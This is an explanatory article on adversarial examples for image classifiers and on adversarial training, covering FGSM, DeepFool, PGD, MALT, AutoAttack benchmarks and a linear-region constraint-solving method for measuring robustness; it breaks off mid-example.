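# Training image classifiers on adversarial examples: linear-region search, constraint solving and the limits of retraining

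## What is an adversarial example, and how is a classifier trained on one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image classification. An attacker takes a photograph that a program labels correctly and shifts its colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the program then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers described this effect in neural networks in 2013, and the most widely used remedy since then has been to train classifiers on images altered in this way.

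### Images as points, and the slope of the loss

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image as three such grids, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in the input space. This space contains every possible image of that size, though most of them look like static.

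A classifier takes a point, computes one score per class, and labels the point with the highest-scoring class. For training, softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose a picture of a cat gets the scores 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The probability of cat is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If a change to the picture moves the scores to 1.5, 2 and 0, the label changes to dog, the probability of cat falls to 0.35 and the loss rises to 1.05.

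The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Training computes the slopes with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the pixels. For the small colour picture, this gives 3,072 numbers, each measuring how fast the loss rises as one value increases. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network, so an attacker who knows the weights can find out with little computation which way to change every pixel to raise the loss.

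Most of the networks in this literature consist of layers of weighted sums, with a rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each sum. A ReLU computes max(z, 0), so it leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. As long as the same units stay active, meaning their inputs are positive, the scores are an exactly linear function of the pixels. The set of images that share one pattern of active units is called a linear region, and a ReLU network divides its whole input space into such regions.

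Two norms are commonly used to measure how slight a change is. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one value of the small colour picture by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms and may leave a visible speck. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an L∞ norm of only 0.031 but an L2 norm of 1.74. An attacker limited to an L2 norm of 0.5 who spreads the change evenly can change each value by only 2.3/255.

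### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were testing the assumption that a network which labels a photograph correctly will also correctly label images that differ from it only slightly. Few people had reason to doubt this, because tiny changes do not turn one object into another and the networks of the time did well on photographs outside their training data.

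Their attack starts from an image x and a wrong label l, and looks for the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier gives x + r the label l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is measured against the wrong label l, so it falls as the network assigns l a higher probability. The other term grows with the size of the change, and the constant c sets how heavily that term counts. If c is very large, the minimum lies at or near r = 0 and the label does not change. If c is very small, the label changes but the image is altered more than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation for different values of c and keeps the smallest change that still produces l. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of finding the minimum c, but since c multiplies the size term, the smallest change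 should come from the largest c that works. They ran each minimisation with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients and gave the attack its name. If the loss were convex, the procedure would find the exact smallest change. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so it finds an adversarial example but not necessarily the nearest one.

The attack worked on every image tested. It altered 64 photographs for AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, by an average of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 grey levels. In the published examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The attack was also tested on a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which classified all of its handwritten training digits correctly. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on those digits to zero, while random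 noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Ordinary testing would hardly ever find such images, because a random change almost never goes in the harmful direction.

The altered digits also fooled networks they had not been made for, which made it harder to attribute the errors to the quirks of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Changes computed against one network transferred only weakly to the other, causing an error rate of 5.9%, but the rate rose to 43% when they scaled the changes up to size 0.1. Random noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%. They speculated that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but conceded that they had no deep understanding of why this happens.

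Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, turned the shortest-change idea into a definition. The pointwise robustness ρ of a classifier f at an image x* is the distance from x* to the nearest image that f labels differently:

ρ(f, x*) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε has f(x) ≠ f(x*) }

Bastani and colleagues measured distance in the L∞ norm, where the 2013 attack had used L2. Let ρ be the distance from an image x* to its nearest adversarial example. If ρ is 5/255, an attacker can flip the label by changing each value by up to 8/255, but not by up to 4/255. A successful attack gives an upper bound on ρ, since the nearest adversarial example is at most as far away as the one found, but a failed attack gives no bound. Computing ρ exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so Bastani and colleagues approximated it by searching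 only the linear region around x*, where the problem becomes a linear program.

### Two ways of training on attacked images

The simpler method, called retraining or adversarial fine-tuning, starts with a trained network. Bastani and colleagues attacked each image in the training set, added the resulting adversarial examples to the set with the correct labels, and continued training at a reduced learning rate. They could then repeat the process on the updated network, starting each round from the original images. The adversarial examples stay fixed during a round while the network changes, so by the end of the round the network is training on attacks against an earlier version of itself.

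The advantage of this method is that it can use a slow attack. Bastani and colleagues timed the L-BFGS attack at about 1.5 seconds per handwritten digit, so attacking 60,000 training images one at a time would take 25 hours. That is acceptable once or twice, but impractical if every image needs a new attack on every pass through the data.

Adversarial training generates attacked images from the current network, so they have to be regenerated as the network changes. Szegedy and colleagues partly did this in 2013 by keeping a pool of adversarial examples and continually replacing a random part of it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made regeneration practical with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single gradient step. They computed new adversarial examples throughout training and gave equal weight to the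 loss on the original image and the loss on the attacked one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what such training is for:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, usually all those whose norm is at most a budget ε. E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Problems of this form are much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues traced them to the statistician Abraham Wald.

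In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images, replaces the originals with the attacked versions, and updates the weights as usual. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those images. But finding the exact maximum is as hard as finding the nearest adversarial example, so every practical method approximates it, for example with the single step of FGSM or the many small steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). A low training loss therefore shows only that the attack used in training no longer works on those images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the most effective defence.

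### How researchers measure the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. For an L∞ budget ε, an image counts towards robust accuracy if the classifier labels it correctly and ρ at that image is larger than ε.

Nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might have changed the classification of some of those images, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound. If the attack is weak, the figure can be high even for a poor defence.

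Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One cause they found was the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every label the same, but the probability of the winning class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to 0, so a gradient-based attack cannot tell which way to change the image. This explained much of the apparent robustness of one published CIFAR-10 defence, and the attack worked again once Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where adversarial examples still exist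 but the gradients no longer lead to them.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it serves as a check on gradient masking. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones found no adversarial example. Croce and Hein proposed the set as a minimal test rather than a conclusive one.

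The choice of attack still affects how classifiers rank. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores for ImageNet classifiers under a 100-step PGD attack and under AutoAttack, using the same 1,000 images. One wide residual network scores 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A smaller model of another design scores 46.0% and 43.1%, so it ranks below the wide residual network under PGD but above it under AutoAttack.

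RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It records the AutoAttack score and any lower score that another attack achieves. It excludes classifiers that generally have zero gradients, make random choices while classifying, or run an optimisation for each image, because Croce and colleagues judged that no standard test is reliable for these. The attacker is assumed to know the network completely.

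Most studies in the field use the same few datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits from census employees and high-school students (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred finer classes, with only 500 training images for each. In robustness papers, "ImageNet" nearly always means the competition subset, which has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The full ImageNet collection has over 14 million images. The organisers kept the competition's test labels secret, so robustness studies generally test on the validation images.

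The accuracies in the table are averages over the 186 adversarially trained RobustBench models that Bunzel (2026) compiled in *VanillaBench*.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training / evaluation images | Usual budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | grey, 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | varies by study | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | colour, 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | L∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
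| CIFAR-10 | colour, 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | colour, 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | L∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, various sizes | 1,000 | 1,281,167 / 50,000 | L∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight of the 255 steps. Researchers settled on these figures because changes of that size should not alter the true label. Budgets can be larger on MNIST because its digits are close to pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, while Bastani and colleagues allowed up to 20/255, or about 0.08. Robust accuracies measured with different budgets or norms are not comparable. The two CIFAR-10 rows use the same test images, and much of the 23-point difference in robust accuracy presumably comes from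 the weaker attacker in the L2 row. That attacker's budget is less than a third of the Euclidean length of a change of 8/255 to every value.

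## Why does local linearity make adversarial images easy to find?

Goodfellow, Szegedy and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, and that in a linear sum over many pixels, many tiny changes add up to a large one. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

### The arithmetic of many small changes

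Take a classifier that computes a single score, w·x. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. A change η to the image moves the score by w·η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each pixel then contributes ε times the size of its weight:

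largest shift = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε ‖w‖₁

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of w. If the weights have average size m, the norm equals mn, so the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and ε is 0.1. The worst change shifts the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If the attacker picks the direction of each pixel's change at random, the contributions of ±0.005 mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the worst case. That factor is the square root of the number of input values, so it rises to 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, both of which have three values per pixel.

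Suppose the digit has a score of 1.96. The attacker must change each pixel by 1.96 / (784 × 0.05) = 0.05 to flip the label, so the nearest adversarial example is at an L∞ distance of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Random changes twice as large would flip the label only if their total effect on the score were 14 standard deviations from its mean. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise far less harmful than smaller adversarial changes.

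The same reasoning works for other norms. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) show that an attack exists if and only if ε times the dual norm of w is at least |w·x|. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual. In the example, w has an L2 norm of 1.4, so the nearest adversarial example lies at a Euclidean distance of 1.96 / 1.4 = 1.4.

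### One step: FGSM

A neural network's loss is not a linear function of the pixels, but near an image x its tangent approximates it:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·η

The gradient now plays the part of w, and the best change within an L∞ budget follows at once:

η = ε · sign(∇L(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one backward pass. For logistic regression, which applies a fixed curve to a linear score, it finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the method assumes that most components of the gradient keep their sign over the whole step, though their size may change.

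With the same budget, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 0.1, where the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Training on random noise gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. Such noise has an expected effect of zero on any linear score, so training on it rarely exposes the network to the harmful direction.

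Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were so linear because designers want them to be easy to optimise. Designers choose ReLUs and maxout units, which are close to linear, and tune older sigmoid networks to stay in the nearly straight part of their curve. For contrast, they tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored reference points. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. But it generalised poorly, and the deeper RBF networks they tried to train had high training error.

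The success of FGSM is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. A wrong label shows that the loss rose along the step, but it may not have risen linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an FGSM image can lie many linear regions away from the original.

### Repeated projection: DeepFool

FGSM spends the whole budget whether or not the image needs it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked instead for the smallest change that flips the label. If a two-class classifier has the linear score f(x) = w·x + b, its boundary is the flat surface where f = 0, and the shortest way there is the perpendicular:

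r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

With several classes there is one boundary for each wrong class k. Let c be the current class, f_k the score of class k, and write

g_k = f_k(x) − f_c(x) and v_k = ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)

The distance to the boundary with class k is |g_k| / ‖v_k‖₂. DeepFool computes this distance for each wrong class, picks the class with the smallest, and moves the image by

r = |g_k| v_k / ‖v_k‖₂²

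For a linear classifier, one projection is enough. For a network, the projected image usually stops short of the true boundary or passes it, so the algorithm computes new gradients at the new point and projects again until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to push the image across the boundary. With two classes, this repeated projection is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. To minimise the L∞ norm instead, the algorithm moves every pixel by the same amount, |g_k| / ‖v_k‖₁, in the direction of the sign of v_k. For the digit with a score of 1.96, this formula again gives 0.05.

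DeepFool thus needs the tangent to be accurate only for the last short step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that it converged in fewer than three steps. One step is usually not enough on larger networks. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) found in *How Local Is Local Enough?* that the first projection changed the label of only 8.5% to 39.4% of images on four ImageNet classifiers. The final image is not guaranteed to be the nearest adversarial example, because the algorithm moves toward the nearest linearised boundary at each step.

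The table gives the average L2 length of the change divided by the length of the image, and the time per image on 2015 hardware.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | – | 0.047 (80 ms) |

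The comparison with FGSM slightly favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it one fixed ε per network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool adapts to each image. In the L∞ norm, the gap on LeNet shrinks to 0.10 for DeepFool against 0.26 for FGSM. The comparison with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, is fairer. DeepFool followed the tangent a few times and found slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS, at least 36 times faster on these two networks.

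### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent keeps FGSM's fixed budget but divides the journey into small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. The linear approximation has to be accurate only over a distance of α at each step. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, so the path was long enough to change direction between steps.

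If the loss were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and PGD, given enough steps, would end at the same point that FGSM reaches in one. In practice, the extra steps make the attack stronger. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes this advantage of iterative attacks as a problem for the linear explanation.

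Mądry and colleagues found a more direct problem with the linear explanation when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at very similar losses but in very different places, with the changes nearly at right angles to one another. Some of the successful changes even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear. The changes agreed less with the gradient as they grew. For small budgets, however, the loss was often linear enough that FGSM ended up close to PGD. The linear approximation therefore gets worse with distance from the original image, and how far it holds depends on the network and the budget.

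### Choosing the wrong class: MALT

An attack can also use linearity to choose which wrong class to target, then use PGD to search for the adversarial image. AutoAttack's targeted attacks push each image towards particular wrong classes. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, and trying them all would take too long, so AutoAttack tries the nine with the highest scores. However, a class with a higher score may have a more distant boundary. For example, if one wrong class trails the correct class by 2 points and closes the gap by 1 point per unit of distance, its boundary is at distance 2. If another trails by 5 points but closes the gap by 5 points per unit, its boundary is at distance 1, even though its score is lower.

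Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by that distance. Their attack, Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting (MALT), takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores and divides each one's score gap to the correct class by the norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients. It then runs AutoAttack's automatic version of PGD towards each of the nine classes with the smallest ratios. DeepFool uses the same ratio to choose a boundary, but recomputes it at every step, while MALT computes it once, at the original image.

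A single computation is enough only if the ranking still holds at the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues distinguish three scales, following earlier theoretical work on random networks. At the microscopic scale, inside one linear region, the network is exactly linear. At the macroscopic scale, it is highly non-linear. The mesoscopic scale is between these two and is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They argue that the gradient changes little relative to its length at this scale. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and only for directions perpendicular to that subspace. Deep image classifiers are far from meeting these conditions, so the case for MALT rests mainly on its empirical performance.

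On nine robust classifiers from RobustBench, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke. On the five ImageNet models, it lowered the measured robust accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, for example from 59.90% to 59.84%, and ran about five times faster than AutoAttack. On the four CIFAR-100 models, it lowered accuracy by a further zero to 0.07 points, at most seven of the 10,000 test images, and ran about 3.5 times faster. RobustBench lists MALT's figure as the best known robust accuracy for two of its CIFAR-100 models. MALT broke some of the additional images only when it targeted a class that the network had ranked 18th or 52nd.

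MALT is faster than AutoAttack because it leaves out every attack except targeted PGD, not because of the ranking itself. Melamed and colleagues count 1,900 forward and backward passes for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack, of which targeted PGD accounts for only 1,800 and the gradient-free Square Attack for 5,000. MALT's better choice of classes made the other attacks unnecessary on these models. However, both the ranking and the attack depend on the gradients, so without Square Attack there is no check on gradient masking.

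### Other explanations of why adversarial examples exist

An attacker can exploit a classifier's near-linearity even if linearity is not the root cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on the mechanism behind them after nearly a decade of research.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because any change with a large enough component along the gradient works. They thought networks trained on the same task share adversarial examples because they learn similar weights. The oldest alternative explanation, from Szegedy and colleagues, compares adversarial examples to the rational numbers and places them in isolated pockets, which Goodfellow and colleagues said could not explain why different networks fail on the same images. They created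 adversarial images for a maxout network and tested them on two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. On images that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, have since measured how broad the regions are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close between the chosen directions too. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes to the image were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. This is strong evidence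 against isolated pockets, but it also shows that the network is not strictly linear and that its boundaries must bend. Any direction at right angles to a flat boundary's perpendicular runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries around an image, so, leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the search would have found no more boundary points after nine directions.

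Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that although the worst-case shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, the ordinary score grows too, and only their ratio matters. They enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels. They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so changing its decision required turning the right half grey, which anyone can see.

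The enlargement test is narrower than it seems. Interpolation fills the new pixels with copies of their neighbours, so the ordinary score grows as fast as the attack. If the new pixels varied independently, the ordinary score would typically grow only with the square root of their number, and the attacker would gain. Vilucchio and colleagues make the dependence exact by asking when an attack can flip a linear model's label without altering the true score v·x. Such an attack exists if and only if

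ε · (smallest value over μ of ‖w − μv‖) ≥ |w·x|

with the norm again the dual one. If the learned weights w point exactly along the true weights v, the left side is zero and no attack of this kind exists, which is what happened with the black and white halves. For random inputs of a fixed typical length and weights that deviate from v at random, the chance that one exists approaches certainty as the number of dimensions grows. High dimension and linearity are therefore dangerous together with a third ingredient, a learned direction that is slightly off.

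Tanay and Griffin's explanation gives a reason for the error in direction. Natural images barely vary in some directions of the input space. A classifier can tilt its boundary a long way along such a direction and still label nearly all the data as before, but the boundary then passes close to every image. In one of their calculations, the variance along the tilt is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, and tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels. If those angles are measured from the boundary midway between the two class averages, the distance from each average to the boundary shrinks by a factor of six. They attributed the tilt to overfitting because stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced it in linear classifiers. This explanation doesn't require a curved boundary, so it is compatible with the flat boundary that FGSM and DeepFool assume and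 explains only why that boundary is so close to the images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well, but people cannot perceive them and small changes can overwrite them. Training only for accuracy encourages a classifier to use these patterns. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a network misclassified them, relabeled them with the class it predicted, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test images well, so it must have learned from the imperceptible patterns.

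That experiment shows that such patterns exist and are useful to a network, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without adding or removing any predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because those in the test datasets came from supervised models. In terms of the linear score, Ilyas and colleagues explain why w gives weight to patterns that no person would use, while the sum over pixels still explains why such a small change can overwrite them.

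Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial vulnerability to superposition. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. In small artificial networks, they could alter robustness by altering the amount of superposition, and adversarial training also altered superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is weaker there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly argues that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the overlap between features determines which directions are sensitive.

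## How does the search of a single linear region work?

A gradient attack follows a tangent, which may stop matching the network partway along the step. Bastani and colleagues avoided this error by searching only the linear region around the image, where the tangent and the network agree exactly. Finding the nearest adversarial example in that region is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all linear. Standard solvers find the true minimum of a linear program, whereas a gradient attack on a curved loss can stop at a worse solution.

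### Writing the network as constraints

The method first turns the network into a list of equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the pixel values of the adversarial image and every layer's outputs for that image.

A fully connected layer computes weighted sums, so each of its units contributes one equation:

output = w·(outputs of the previous layer) + b

Here w contains the unit's weights and b is a constant. A convolutional layer gives the same kind of equations because it also computes weighted sums, but over small patches of the image and with the same weights at every position.

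A ReLU needs more than one equation. If its input is z and its output is a, then

either z < 0 and a = 0, or z ≥ 0 and a = z.

Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window, lead to a similar choice. Any position in the window can hold the largest value, so a 2 × 2 window gives four alternatives.

The last constraints require the score of a chosen wrong label ℓ to be at least as high as the score of every other class, which takes nine inequalities for a network with ten classes. The softmax at the end of the network needs no constraint because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

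Bastani and colleagues proved that these constraints have a solution for a given image exactly when the network gives that image the label ℓ. The pointwise robustness ρ is therefore the L∞ distance to the nearest image that satisfies the constraints for some wrong label. This formulation is exact, but it is too hard to solve for a network of useful size.

### Why the either-or makes the problem hard

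The difficulty comes from the ReLUs and the max-pooling windows. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The pairs (z, a) of a ReLU's input and output do not form a convex set. For example, (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are both possible, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) is not, because a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0. The set of allowed solutions to a linear program is convex, so a solver that can't improve its answer by a small move has found the best answer overall. Without convexity, a much better answer may exist elsewhere.

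One way to solve the exact problem is to set each ReLU as active or inactive, solve the resulting linear program, and repeat this for every combination. Eight ReLUs have 256 combinations, and 1,000 ReLUs have about 10³⁰¹. Some of these combinations don't occur for any image, but a large network still has far too many to check.

### Keeping the alternative that the image satisfies

Bastani and colleagues made the choice once for each ReLU, using the training image itself. They ran the image x* through the network and recorded which units were active. For each unit, they kept the alternative that x* satisfies and dropped the other:

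- If the unit is inactive on x*, require z ≤ 0 and a = 0.
- If the unit is active on x*, require z ≥ 0 and a = z.

The two alternatives exclude each other, so x* always determines which one applies. In a max-pooling window, the position with the largest value for x* must keep the largest value. This condition is also a set of linear inequalities.

The paper's formula swaps the two outputs, giving a = z for inactive units and a = 0 for active ones. The patent application for the method, *Neural Network Image Classifier* (2017), repeats the mistake in both symbols and words. It must be a misprint, since both documents give the full either-or condition correctly elsewhere. The printed version would also set the output of every active unit to zero and pass on negative values from the inactive ones, so the constraints would no longer describe the network.

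With the choices fixed, only linear constraints remain. In the first layer, each z is a linear function of the pixels, so the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 cuts the input space in two along a flat surface and keeps the half containing x*. In the next layer, the inputs are weighted sums of the first layer's outputs. An inactive unit contributes zero to these sums and an active unit contributes a linear function of the pixels, so the sums are linear in the pixels too. In symbols, the inputs to the second layer of ReLUs are

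W₂ D (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are the constants, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. D would normally change with x, but here it stays fixed. The same argument carries on through the remaining layers, so every ReLU in the network contributes one half of the input space, cut off by a flat surface.

The linear region is the intersection of all these halves. Each half is convex, because the line segment between any two points on the same side of a flat surface stays on that side, so the intersection is convex too. A convex set with a finite number of flat walls is a convex polyhedron. Many of the halves do not contribute a wall, because the others already confine the region to a smaller space. In Bastani and colleagues' example, a network with eight hidden units, only two of the units give walls to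 the region around the chosen training point.

Bastani and colleagues call this step convex restriction, and the patent application calls it convex strengthening. Dropping an alternative can remove solutions but never adds any. Convex relaxation instead replaces the either-or constraint with a larger convex set, which keeps every solution but adds some that the network could never produce.

### The linear program

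The L∞ distance is a maximum over pixels, which is not a linear function, but one extra unknown t makes it linear:

minimise t, subject to

- −t ≤ xᵢ − x*ᵢ ≤ t for every pixel i
- the equations for every layer
- z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 for every ReLU, whichever holds for x*
- score of ℓ ≥ score of j for every other class j

The pixel inequalities, two per pixel or 1,568 for an MNIST digit, place x inside a cube centred on x*, with sides of length 2t. Solving the program amounts to growing the cube until it touches the part of the region where ℓ has the highest score. Keeping the pixel values between black and white would take another two inequalities per pixel, which are also linear. The patent application allows any measure of distance, but the L2 norm makes the objective quadratic, so a linear program solver can't solve it.

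An exact calculation would solve the problem for every wrong label and take the smallest distance. To save time, Bastani and colleagues solved it only for the label with the second-highest score on x*. That label often, but not always, has the nearest boundary. MALT later addressed this weakness in score-based targeting.

### A network with two pixels

The whole calculation fits on a few lines for a network with two pixels and two ReLUs:

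h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4

Suppose the network gives one label when s is positive and the other when s is negative. For the image (1, 0.5), both ReLUs have an input of 0.5, so both are active and s = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The search keeps the active alternative for each, which gives the constraints

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.

The region is a wedge with its tip at (0.5, 0.5), opening towards larger values of x₁. Everywhere inside it,

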